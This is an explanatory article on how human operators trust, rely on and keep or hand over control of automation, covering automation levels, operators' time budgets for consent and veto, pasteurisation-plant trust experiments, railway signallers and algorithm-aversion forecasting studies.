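# Why operators keep control of decisions, and when time pressure makes them hand authority to automation

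## What it means to hand a decision to automation

Automation is technology that does work a person would otherwise do. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on when people rely on machines, Lee and See define it broadly to include technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Nuclear reactors, airliners, missile batteries and programming tools all use automation. In each, someone has chosen which decisions the machine may make by itself and which it must leave to the operator, the person responsible for the running system. Operators often keep decisions that a machine could make, but they also hand decisions over, especially when events move faster than a person can follow.

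Suppose an operator is alone on the night shift at a chemical works when an alarm sounds for rising pressure in a storage tank. The control computer recommends shutting the valve that feeds the tank, and the operator has a minute to decide. Shutting the valve would spoil the batch and lose a day's output. If the pressure reading is right, the tank will burst unless the valve is shut, but the reading may be wrong because a technician was due to test the sensor that night.

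The works could have set up its computer in any of four ways. In an advisory role, the computer displays a recommendation, and the operator decides whether to shut the valve from her own panel. In consent mode, the computer shuts the valve only if she approves. In veto mode, it shuts the valve at the end of a countdown unless she stops it. Under full automatic action, it shuts the valve immediately, and she learns of it afterwards.

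These arrangements differ in authority, meaning the right to make a decision and have it carried out, not just advise on it. A practical test is what happens if the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is attending to a second alarm. The valve stays open if the automation can only advise or needs her consent, but it shuts if she only has a veto. Consent and veto modes differ in this way even though they can look almost identical on a screen, each showing a proposal and a button.

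### Levels of automation

The best-known ranking of such arrangements is the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how control of remotely operated underwater vehicles should change with the degree of automation. At the first level, the person does the whole job. From the second to the fourth, the computer offers options and eventually recommends one, but the person has to act. At the fifth, consent mode, the computer acts if the person approves, and at the sixth, veto mode, it acts unless the person objects. From the seventh upwards, the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in when it reports to the person, which may be always, on request, or only when its program calls for a report. At the tenth, it also determines whether to act at all.

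A single ladder doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. Lee and See use a later division into four kinds of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. In all four set-ups at the chemical works, the sensor and the computer acquire and analyse the information, and the computer identifies a preferred response. The set-ups differ only in who has the right to carry out that response. An operator with full authority over the valve may therefore still depend on automation for everything she knows about the tank.

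The ladder of automation levels also doesn't account for how much time the person has. Level six gives her a veto, for example, but she may have too few seconds to use it.

### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment when action still works. That last moment can come well before the damage does. If a tank would burst 70 seconds after the alarm and the valve takes 10 seconds to close, the command to close it must come within 60 seconds, which is the time budget.

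For a person to control the outcome, four steps have to fit inside it:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget

An operator might take 8 seconds to notice the alarm and turn to the right screen, 25 to understand the readings and rule out a sensor test, and 10 to decide that the batch is worth losing. Pressing "approve" takes 2 more, so consent mode takes 45 seconds in total, with 15 to spare. If the computer only gave advice, she would have to find the valve on her panel and close it herself, which might take 12 seconds instead of 2. She would then need 55 seconds, with only 5 to spare.

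If the budget is only 40 seconds, consent mode fails. The operator's approval arrives 5 seconds late and the tank bursts, even though she is doing her job properly. Veto mode can still work if we assume that a veto requires only a narrower check, which is whether she knows of any reason to stop the valve from closing. If she insisted on the same full examination, she would still need 45 seconds and gain nothing. For the narrower check, after the 8 seconds she needs to notice, she might take 12 to check the maintenance log for a sensor test, 5 to decide and 2 to press "cancel", for a total of 27 seconds.

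When there are only 20 seconds to act, a veto doesn't work either. The valve closes on time and the tank is safe, but the operator had no real chance to object, and if the sensor was faulty, she has lost the batch for nothing. The system is in practice fully automatic, even though the "cancel" button is still on the screen.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Time she needs | Budget of 60 s | Budget of 40 s | Budget of 20 s |
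|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Valve stays open | 55 s | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Consent mode | Valve stays open | 45 s | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Veto mode | Valve shuts | 27 s | Can stop it | Can stop it | Cannot stop it |
| Full automatic action | Valve shuts | None | No say | No say | No say |

If the operator runs out of time, consent mode leaves a needed action undone, while veto mode carries out an action that nobody has checked. Which error is worse depends on the system, and a designer who chooses between the modes is partly choosing which one to risk. The figures for veto mode are also optimistic, because they are based on the computer waiting until the last useful second to act. A cautious designer would have it act sooner, which would leave the operator less time to object.

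The four times also vary. Workload researchers divide the time a task requires by the time available, and one rule of thumb puts overload at 70 to 80 per cent. The operator with 60 seconds is at 75 per cent, and so may be overloaded despite having time to spare. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) describes how time pressure affects the middle steps. In one family of models, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, then decides. A deadline can lower the threshold, making decisions faster but more often wrong. Attention narrows to the most conspicuous signals, and stress makes people consider fewer alternatives and commit to their first choice. Experts are less affected when long practice has given them quick rules that work.

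If the operator has 40 seconds to do 45 seconds of work, she might finish in 38 and approve in time, but she may have done so by not checking the sensor. For this reason, Neerincx and colleagues tie meaningful human control to when people decide and how long they have to make an informed judgement, as well as to who decides. Approvals that always meet the deadline are weak evidence that anyone is in control.

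### Trust, self-confidence and reliance

An operator may be unable to keep control of a decision because she lacks time. Whether she wants to keep it depends on other factors, several of which people treat as one when they speak of "trusting the machine."

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. They chose this definition after reviewing earlier work, in which researchers disagree about whether trust is an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the state of being vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, such as using the automation or following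 its advice, regardless of what the operator says about trusting it.

Trust in automation needs to be distinguished from use of it because other factors also affect whether an operator uses it. One is self-confidence, the operator's expectation of doing the same job well by hand. An operator with moderate trust in the computer will tend to work manually if she is fully confident in her own skill, and to leave the computer on if she has no such confidence. Experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant have measured this. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the automation on and the time available also matter. Lee and See point out that an operator can trust the automation and intend to use it, but have too few seconds to engage it. A log of her manual work would not show whether she trusted the automation.

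In their account, trust rests on three things: what the automation has done so far, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Trust can also be more or less specific. The operator at the chemical works might sensibly trust the valve controller and distrust the pressure sensor, or trust the sensor except on nights when a technician is testing it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do.

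Poor calibration in either direction leads to error. The usual terms for the two errors, disuse and misuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley. Disuse is not using automation where it would do better than the person. Misuse is relying on it where the person should have checked or overruled it, and they list monitoring failures and biased decisions among its results. The word "misuse" is slightly unfortunate because it suggests sabotage or carelessness, while an operator can misuse a machine in this sense even when she follows her training exactly.

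Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and they put a good part of the blame on designers who forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose the computer checks the tank 100,000 times and the pressure is truly dangerous in 100 of those checks. The alarm catches 99 of the 100 and errs in only 1 per cent of the harmless checks. But there are 99,900 harmless checks, so it sounds falsely 999 times, and only about one in eleven of its 1,098 alarms is real. An operator who takes her time over this alarm has correctly learned that it is usually false. The designer can make the alarm less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. If the designer leaves it alone, people will stop responding to it.

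### Reasons for keeping a decision

The most obvious reason operators keep control is distrust after a failure. If the automation wrongly shut a valve last month, the operator may now want to approve every closure. Her caution may be justified, but it can also outlast its cause. Lee and See describe a loop in which people do not use a system they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do and their distrust tends to persist. The problem is worst for automation that carries out actions. An operator can check a warning display against the raw readings without following its advice, but she has to let a controller run a valve to see how well it does.

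The wish to stay in control is harder to define. Part of it is practical, since people who do a job by hand know things about it that no display shows. Lee and See quote a boiler operator, recorded by Shoshana Zuboff, who used to judge the furnace by its sound and the colour of the fire and felt uncomfortable away from them. But a person may also want a say for its own sake. An operator who accepts that the computer makes better decisions about the valve but still wants to make them herself would be evidence of this, because distrust could not explain her preference.

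A third reason operators keep control is that they expect to answer for what the system does. In *Human-centred automation for ATM* (air traffic management), Dekker recalls that Charlie Billings, a former NASA researcher, argued that the human controller will ultimately be held responsible and that nobody can fairly be responsible for something over which they lack full authority. Lee and See suggest that operators may feel this more strongly with machines than with colleagues, because responsibility seems shared between two people but seems to stay with the operator when the partner is a computer.

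Billings's argument is usually a case for leaving authority with the person. But an operator who has 20 seconds to veto a decision but needs 27 has authority only on paper, and the argument then becomes a reason not to blame her. Either she gets more time, or responsibility has to move to whoever chose the mode.

### Two ways of giving it up

An operator can hand over a decision in the moment. For example, when three alarms sound at once, she might switch the tank to automatic and turn to the others. This leaves the choice with the person who can see the situation, but handing over takes time, so the time pressure that makes delegation attractive can also make it impossible. If she needs 8 seconds to notice the alarm, 10 to see that she cannot deal with it herself, and 4 to make the switch, the handover takes 22 seconds. She can do it if she has 40 seconds, but not if she has 20.

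Advance delegation gives a machine authority, by design, rule or mode setting, for situations that have not yet arisen. Lee and See report a proposal that automation should have final authority over the decisions and actions that must go to it when time is critical, because an operator may have no time to engage the automation. Neerincx and colleagues recommend a softer version, in which teams of people and software prepare "plays", patterns of coordinated action modelled on a sports playbook, and work agreements that settle in advance how much autonomy the software has and what it must report. At a chemical works, a play might be to shut the feed and tell the operator if two independent sensors both show dangerous pressure.

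Delegating a decision in advance lets people think without time pressure, but the person who grants the authority may be an engineer or a regulator who will never sit at the control panel. The choice then depends on her trust in the machine, not the operator's. This can go wrong when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave operators with whatever jobs are left over, which Parasuraman and Riley call abuse of automation. Whoever delegates also has to guess the conditions the machine will face, since weather or poor maintenance can degrade a machine that performed well when she made the rule.

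The operator can account for some of that uncertainty in the rule. For example, the works might allow automatic closure only while both sensors are in service, and return the decision to her whenever a technician takes one out for testing. She then needs to know, before any alarm sounds, that she is again responsible for deciding whether to close the valve.

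## Operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant: trust after faults

Much of the evidence on how faults change an operator's trust comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. In experiments published in the 1990s, Bonnie Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee (who later wrote the review with See) had people run the plant and choose whether to control its pumps by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Participants kept authority over the mode and could switch whenever they wanted. They also had time to think. Raeth and Reising (1998), who adapted the results for fighter cockpits in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, report a colleague's remark that the plant ran much more slowly than military flying does. The experiments are therefore about what operators prefer when nothing forces their choice.

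### How the plant worked

In Muir's version, raw milk flows into a main vat and a pump sends it to a heater. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt this plant and describes its rules. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85°C goes to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the main vat to be heated again, and hotter milk is burned and discarded. The participant tries to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. In manual mode, she changes the flow by typing in a new target for the pump. In automatic mode, the controller matches the pump to the incoming milk.

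Lee and Moray used a version of the simulated plant that processed orange juice, with two pumps and a heater. Each had its own automatic controller, so a participant could run one by hand and leave the others on automatic. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), each participant in the 1992 experiment completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and a pump was faulty on trials 26 and 40. The faulty pump's output differed from its set rate by an error that varied from moment to moment around an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent. With a 30 per cent fault, for example, a pump set to 50 units might deliver about 35.

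After every trial, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10. The instructions told them to assess the plant's performance by its predictability and dependability, and by their faith and trust in it. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) argues that this wording may have led people to tie their trust to performance, so the close link between the two in the results may partly come from the wording.

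### How trust fell and recovered

Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault. In Jieun Lee's summary of the 1992 results, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered even while the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level.

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. With the coefficients that Raeth and Reising give, multiplied out and rounded, it is:

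trust now = 0.570 × trust last trial − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × fault last trial + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance last trial + noise

Performance is the plant's output as a percentage of its best possible output. Fault is 0 if the pump works and otherwise a code from 1 to 4 for the size of the error. The noise term covers everything else that affected a rating.

Trust has inertia because 57 per cent of the last rating carries over. That rating already includes the drop caused by last trial's fault, so the term for that fault has a plus sign to offset part of the drop that carries over. A 30 per cent fault, coded 3, lowers trust by 2.2 points at once, but only 0.4 of a point of that drop remains one trial later if the pump is working again. The performance terms work the same way with the signs reversed, and each 10-point fall in performance lowers trust by a further 0.6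 of a point at first.

Adding data from two or three trials back didn't improve the fit, so Lee and Moray included data from only one trial back. In their model, an operator's earlier experience of the plant affects her trust only through the values from that trial.

Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, point out that the model adds these quantities without justification and needs measurements of faults and performance that may not be available in other settings. With perfect performance and no faults, trust would also settle at an impossible 11.4 out of 10.

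### When an operator switches to manual control

In their 1994 paper, Lee and Moray found that operators used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher. Two other things mattered as well, according to Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*: how much the operator had been using the automation already, and her individual bias. In outline, the model is:

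use now = pull × use last trial + weight × (trust − self-confidence) + bias + noise

Use is the share of a trial that the operator spends on automatic control. The pull is her tendency to stay with the previous setting, and the weight is how strongly she responds to the gap between trust and self-confidence. The bias is her standing preference for automatic or manual control, and noise is again whatever the other terms leave out.

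Suppose an operator's self-confidence stays at 7 and the plant runs at 80 per cent of its best. Without faults, the fitted trust equation gives her a trust score of 9.1. For the use equation, this example uses invented values of 0.5 for the pull, 10 percentage points for the weight and 25 for the bias. With these values, she would split her time evenly between automatic and manual control if her trust equalled her self-confidence. At a trust score of 9.1, she spends 92 per cent of her time on automatic.

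Now the pump develops a 30 per cent fault and performance drops to 70. Her trust becomes 5.2 (carried over) − 2.2 (the fault) + 4.3 (performance now) − 1.0 (performance last trial) = 6.3, which is 0.7 below her self-confidence. Her use becomes 46 (the pull) − 7 (the gap) + 25 (the bias) = 64 per cent. If the fault continues, she goes over to mostly manual control on the next trial:

| Trial | Fault | Performance | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Time on automatic |
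|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | None | 80 | 9.1 | +2.1 | 92% |
| First with fault | 30% | 70 | 6.3 | −0.7 | 64% |
| Second with fault | 30% | 70 | 5.7 | −1.3 | 44% |
| Third with fault | 30% | 70 | 5.3 | −1.7 | 30% |

On the first faulty trial, the operator already trusts herself more than the controller, yet she leaves it on for most of the time. A colleague with the same ratings who had been working entirely by hand would use it for only 18 per cent of the trial. The whole difference comes from the tendency to keep the previous setting. Because of this tendency, a brief fault may not make her switch to manual control. If the pump recovers after one trial and performance returns to 80, her trust returns to 8.5 and her use of the controller rises to 72 per cent.

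In the table, trust keeps falling as long as the fault lasts, but Lee and Moray's participants began to regain trust while the fault continued. The equation can reproduce this recovery only if performance improves despite the fault, perhaps because the operator learns to compensate for it.

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that a model of this kind accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. Another experiment with different faults gave similar results. The biases corresponded to what the operators thought of automation in general, so they were more than a statistical convenience.

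In a later experiment with 24 people, Gao and Lee found that participants spent nearly all of a trial on automatic control or nearly none of it, a pattern the equation fails to predict. They reproduced it by adding a threshold, so that a simulated operator changes modes only when the gap between trust and self-confidence is large enough. In one condition the model accounted for 79 per cent of the variance with the threshold and 6 per cent without it. An operator may therefore stay on automatic after her trust falls a little below her self-confidence. If she has switched to manual, she may stay there after the machine recovers for longer than her ratings would suggest.

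### When the person was right and the machine was wrong

Subtracting self-confidence from trust assumes the two are separate, which may not be true. Yang and colleagues showed 75 people a series of pictures and later asked them, 40 times, which of two pictures they had seen before. Each person first answered alone, then saw a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. They then made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid. On a scale of 0 to 100, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, while a right one raised it by only 1.2 to 1.9. An imbalance like this may partly explain why people reject algorithms after seeing them err.

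Yang and colleagues expected trust to fall more after a failure when the person could do the task without help. When the final answer was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person's own first answer had been right and by 4.2 if it had been wrong. The difference is in the expected direction but only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

People had only two pictures to choose from, so anyone who started with the right answer and ended with the wrong one must have switched to the aid's answer. These people lost the most trust in the aid. People who kept a right answer when the aid was wrong lost only 3.7 points of trust, less than people who had been wrong all along, so competence alone did not increase the loss of trust after a failure.

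The evidence for the opposite case is firmer. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the person's first answer had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right, and the difference was clearly significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that trust and self-confidence are probably not independent. If so, an operator's experience of her own skill may affect her choice of mode both through her self-confidence and through how she judges the machine.

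### Whether distrust spreads

In two experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but did not spread to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. The pump, for instance, both controlled the flow and displayed information about it. An operator who finds that the display is wrong has some reason to doubt the pump's control too, but little reason to doubt a heater that works separately.

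They also found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Participants used automation they trusted and did the job by hand otherwise, so this loss of trust could lead to disuse. After a harmless fault in one function, an operator might take over another function that was working well.

Similar machines are a harder test of whether distrust spreads from one machine to another than a pump and a heater, which are easy to tell apart. Earlier research had suggested that one unreliable machine in a group could lower trust in all of them, which researchers call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues put 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic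 cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones, watched the drones for errors, and chose one to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable.

The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. The researchers had given the drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, in case this helped pilots judge them separately, but it made no detectable difference. With 13 pilots, the researchers could easily have missed a modest pull-down effect, and Lyons says the result needs replication. The result agrees with Muir and Moray's finding that people can confine distrust to the machine that caused it. This took effort, though, as the pilots reported a higher workload with the unreliable drone than with the reliable ones.

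### What failed to replicate

Muir had also proposed an account of how trust in a machine develops, adapted from research on trust between people. She suggested that trust depends at first on predictability (whether the machine behaves consistently), later on dependability (whether the operator can count on the machine as a whole), and eventually on faith that the machine will cope with situations nobody has yet seen. Muir and Moray's data showed the opposite order. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at the beginning, then dependability, and finally predictability. Many researchers have cited this surprising result.

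Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and did not find this sequence. Instead, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Their participants also used automatic control more often than manual, unlike those in the original experiment. The failed replication concerns how trust develops and does not by itself overturn Muir and Moray's findings about harmless faults or the spread of distrust.

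Jieun Lee, the replication's first author, gives more detail in a doctoral thesis that describes a full rerun of the experiment with 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. The group was small, but a calculation beforehand had suggested that ten would be enough to detect the original link between faith and early trust. Across the thesis's experiments, trust grew with use, fell after faults and recovered when the system ran without errors, as in the earlier work. But in the pasteurisation plant, faults had a relatively small effect on trust.

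Lee attributes the greater use of automatic control to automation having become ordinary over thirty years. That is plausible, but the participants also came from a different country and population, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. In the 1994 model, these students would have a larger bias towards automatic control, so it would take a worse fault to make them switch to manual control.

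### Railway signallers

Participants in the pasteurisation experiments had known their plant for a few days at most, and ruining the juice harmed nobody. British railway signallers work with automation for years, and their mistakes delay real trains. On parts of the network, Automated Route Setting (ARS) uses the timetable to set each train's route and decides which late trains get priority. The signaller keeps authority over ARS and can switch it off completely, disable it on one section of track, or set a route herself before it does. But ARS sets routes without asking for consent or announcing them in advance, so a signaller who wants a different route has to anticipate its choice and act first.

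Researchers watched 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All the signallers had at least five years' experience of ARS. Each session ran from 4:30 to 6:00 pm, and the observers recorded what the signaller was doing every five seconds. They visited each workstation three times, and the timetabled traffic was almost identical each time, so differences between sessions at the same workstation should mostly come from the signaller and not the trains.

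Across all the sessions, signallers spent between 1 and 19 per cent of their time intervening, with an average of 9 per cent. They spent between 4 and 66 per cent of their time doing nothing related to signalling. One signaller chose not to use ARS at all.

Signallers who intervened least at their workstations were more likely than those who intervened most to agree that they trusted ARS, which fits the laboratory finding that people use the automation they trust. They were also more likely to say that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. Ratings of its competence, the main basis of trust for Muir and Moray, did not differ significantly between the groups. Because ARS runs trains every day, signallers are presumably already convinced that it can do the job, so they would differ in how well they understand it instead.

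These comparisons are fragile because the groups were small, with eight low interveners and five high ones, and the researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity. They found nine significant differences, but chance alone would produce about three in that many tests. It is also unclear whether signallers intervene less because they trust ARS or come to trust it by intervening less.

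In the laboratory, Muir and Moray's participants watched automation more closely when they trusted it less, but signallers who monitored a lot gave similar trust ratings to those who monitored little. Watching the screens is part of signallers' job whether or not they trust ARS, and they need to follow the trains to intervene at the right moment.

Fixed personal habits do not fully explain the differences either. The researchers happened to observe one signaller twice at the same workstation, on days when it was reportedly running smoothly, and he intervened much more on one day than on the other. They could not explain why. A stable bias like the one in Lee and Moray's model would not produce that difference, and if there had been no recent fault, faults would not explain it either.

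The signallers also rarely had to choose between automatic and manual control of a whole component, as operators of the pasteurisation plant did. Earlier research on ARS had found that signallers seldom switched it off except in extreme disruption, and usually corrected one decision at a time. The researchers count these corrections as disuse, but they recorded only activity and trust, not delays. Some of the signallers who intervened most may have been preventing bad routes, and others doing work that ARS would have done just as well.

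## Forecasting and delegation experiments: the wish to keep a say

A signaller who sets a route by hand may expect ARS to choose a worse one, or she may simply want to choose it herself. An observer cannot tell which from her actions. Forecasting experiments can better separate these motives, because researchers can pay people for accuracy, let them choose between their own forecasts and a machine's, and calculate how much money the choice cost them. Anyone who keeps the decision while expecting the machine to do better must want something besides accuracy.

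### After seeing an algorithm err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) define the term as the tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. They use "algorithm" to mean any formula or rule that turns data into a forecast. Their five studies had 2,367 participants in total.

In the first study, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They saw application data on real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful each had been compared with classmates, as a percentile. Analysts had built a statistical model from the same kind of data. One group first made 15 forecasts and learned how accurate they had been. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether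 their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all ten students, so nobody who chose the model could overrule it on a single case.

The model was more accurate in every study. On the student task, people's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's. When the task was to predict how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In all four studies that compared the groups, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 per cent had seen the model forecast more accurately than the human. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its forecasts, although in one study that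 difference could have been chance (p = 0.11).

The largest study used the airline task and had 1,036 online participants. *Reproducing the original findings*, a teaching page that reruns the analysis, gives the number of people who made each choice. The table shows the share of participants who made each choice and how many of the 50 states each group expected the model and themselves to rank exactly right.

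| Forecasts seen before choosing | People | Chose the model | Exact ranks expected from the model | Exact ranks expected from themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 267 | 54% | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Their own | 261 | 60% | 25.2 | 8.4 |
| The model's | 253 | 44% | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| Both | 255 | 42% | 15.8 | 8.6 |

The model got about 6 states exactly right, and people got about 2. The control group had expected far too much of the model, so some of what looks like aversion among people who saw it at work is a reasonable lowering of expectations.

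Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human. In all four studies, seeing the model perform reduced people's confidence in it, rated on a five-point scale, while seeing the human perform reduced confidence in the human in only one. People's estimates of how many ranks the model and they themselves would predict exactly support the claim less clearly. Compared with the control group, people who saw only the model's errors expected half as many exact predictions from it, and people who saw only their own errors expected half as many from themselves.

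Lower expectations do not fully explain the choices, though. Every group still expected the model to outperform them, yet most people who had seen its forecasts bet on their own.

### Choosing against one's own estimate

Dietvorst and colleagues looked at participants in the airline study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Of these, 63 per cent chose the model if they had not seen it perform and 55 per cent if they had. The rest bet on the forecaster they considered less likely to be perfect. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. In Lee and Moray's model of the pasteurisation plant, which predicts manual control from the gap between trust and self-confidence, this preference would count as a bias towards manual control.

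The wish to decide for oneself can explain only part of this reluctance to use the model. In another study, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first study, after seeing the same forecasts the stranger had seen. They too were less likely to choose the model once they had seen it err. Neither option let them decide for themselves, so here they were judging a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's.

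But these participants bet on the model more often than people choosing between the model and themselves. The ratings do not support overconfidence as the explanation. Participants were slightly more confident in the stranger's forecasts than people in the first study had been in their own, and the model's lead over the human in these ratings was no larger than in that study. This suggests that people held on to their own forecasts partly because they were their own. The comparison is between two separate experiments, so it is only suggestive.

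Self-confidence matters in other cases. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, instead of only those within 5, people became more confident in their own forecasts. Their confidence in the model did not change significantly, but fewer of them chose it.

Later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, reported in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggests that people take risks in pursuit of exceptional accuracy. This is a rival explanation for preferring human judgment, and it requires neither distrust of machines nor a wish for control. Suppose an algorithm always misses by 10 percentiles, while a person misses by 2 on half of all forecasts and by 30 on the other half. The algorithm is better on average, because the person's average miss is 16. But someone who cares only about nearly perfect forecasts should choose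 the person, who makes them half the time.

This may explain some choices, but it fits the 2015 results poorly. People in every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction, so anyone gambling on perfection should have chosen the model.

### A small right to adjust

All-or-nothing choices don't show how much control people want. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), participants could sometimes change the algorithm's forecasts after choosing to use it. The task was to predict high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and the researchers told everyone that the algorithm was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

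In a laboratory study with 288 people, 32 per cent of those who had to accept a model's forecasts unchanged if they used it chose the model. The share was 76 per cent among people who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent among people who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts entirely.

A second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

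| Permitted change to each forecast | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Participants were almost equally willing to use the model whether they could move its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles or up to 10. If they wanted to adjust the forecasts only to correct the model's mistakes, the right to move them by 10 should have been worth much more to them. They earned 50 cents if their average error was within 5 percentiles, and 10 cents less for each further 5, so they would earn 20 cents at the model's usual error of 17.5. Someone who moved every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would cut the error to about 15.5 and still earn 20 cents. With up to 10 percentiles to use, someone who always adjusted correctly could have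 earned 10 or 20 cents more.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but not necessarily more of it. Another reading is that participants did not work out how much the adjustment was worth. Each person saw only one limit on how far they could adjust the model's forecasts, so nobody could compare a limit of 10 percentiles with a limit of 2. People offered both might well have preferred the larger.

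A third study tested whether this willingness lasts after people see the model's errors. Researchers had 818 online participants make ten forecasts using the model alone, the model with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles, or the model with unlimited adjustments. Participants then learned how accurate they had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. In every group, more than 80 per cent chose a method that used the model. Participants who had been limited to 10 percentiles were as satisfied with the process as those who could make any change.

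Being able to adjust the model also made people more willing to give up that control later. In the second round, 30 per cent of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts. This fits the loop that Lee and See describe, in which people have to use automation to learn what it can do. However, the people who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own, so they had no feedback to show them that they might do worse than the model.

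In the second round, people who made limited adjustments missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as people who used the model unchanged (18.2). People who made unlimited adjustments missed by 20.3, and those who relied only on themselves missed by 24.5. Letting people make small adjustments did little harm to accuracy here and led many more people to use the model.

If a right worth almost nothing is enough to make people accept a machine, a designer could win an operator's acceptance with a control that has little effect. For example, the "cancel" button at the chemical works might reassure the operator even though she has no time to press it.

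### What people pay for control

Forecasting experiments suggest that people value having a say, but the experiments do not measure how much money people would give up for it. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) measured the control premium, which is the amount of money a person will give up to keep control of her own payoff, by asking students to bet on themselves or on a partner.

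The main difficulty is overconfidence, because a student who bets on herself may overrate her chances and think she is maximising her earnings. Owens and colleagues therefore measured beliefs before anyone knew there would be a bet. Each participant spent 15 seconds looking at each of twenty logic questions, ten that she would later answer and ten others that her partner would answer. For every question, she estimated the chance of a correct answer.

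A payment rule gave her a reason to be honest. The computer could pick one of her estimates and compare it with a random percentage. If her estimate was higher, she would win $20 if the answer to that question was correct. If it was lower, she would get a lottery ticket that paid $20 with the chance the computer had drawn. If she believed her chance was 50 per cent but said 70, and the computer drew 60, she would have a 50 per cent chance of winning instead of 60.

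After this stage, participants made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if the participant answered a certain question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered a different question correctly. The screen showed her earlier estimates of how likely each of them was to be right. A participant who wanted only money would choose the bet she had rated more likely to pay, even if her estimates were wrong, so any choice of the other bet reveals a preference that overconfidence cannot explain.

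Participants would have bet on themselves half the time if they had held accurate beliefs and cared only about money. With their overconfident beliefs, they would have done so in 56.3 per cent of choices if money were all that mattered to them, but they did so in 59.9 per cent. About a third of the excess over half therefore came from the wish for control and the rest from overconfidence.

Suppose a participant gives herself a 50 per cent chance and her partner 54 per cent. The bet on herself is worth 0.50 × $20 = $10.00 on average, and the bet on her partner is worth 0.54 × $20 = $10.80. If she bets on herself here but switches to her partner once his chance reaches 58 per cent, she is willing to give up 80 cents on average to keep control, but not $1.60. Her price for control is between the two, and the midpoint is $1.20.

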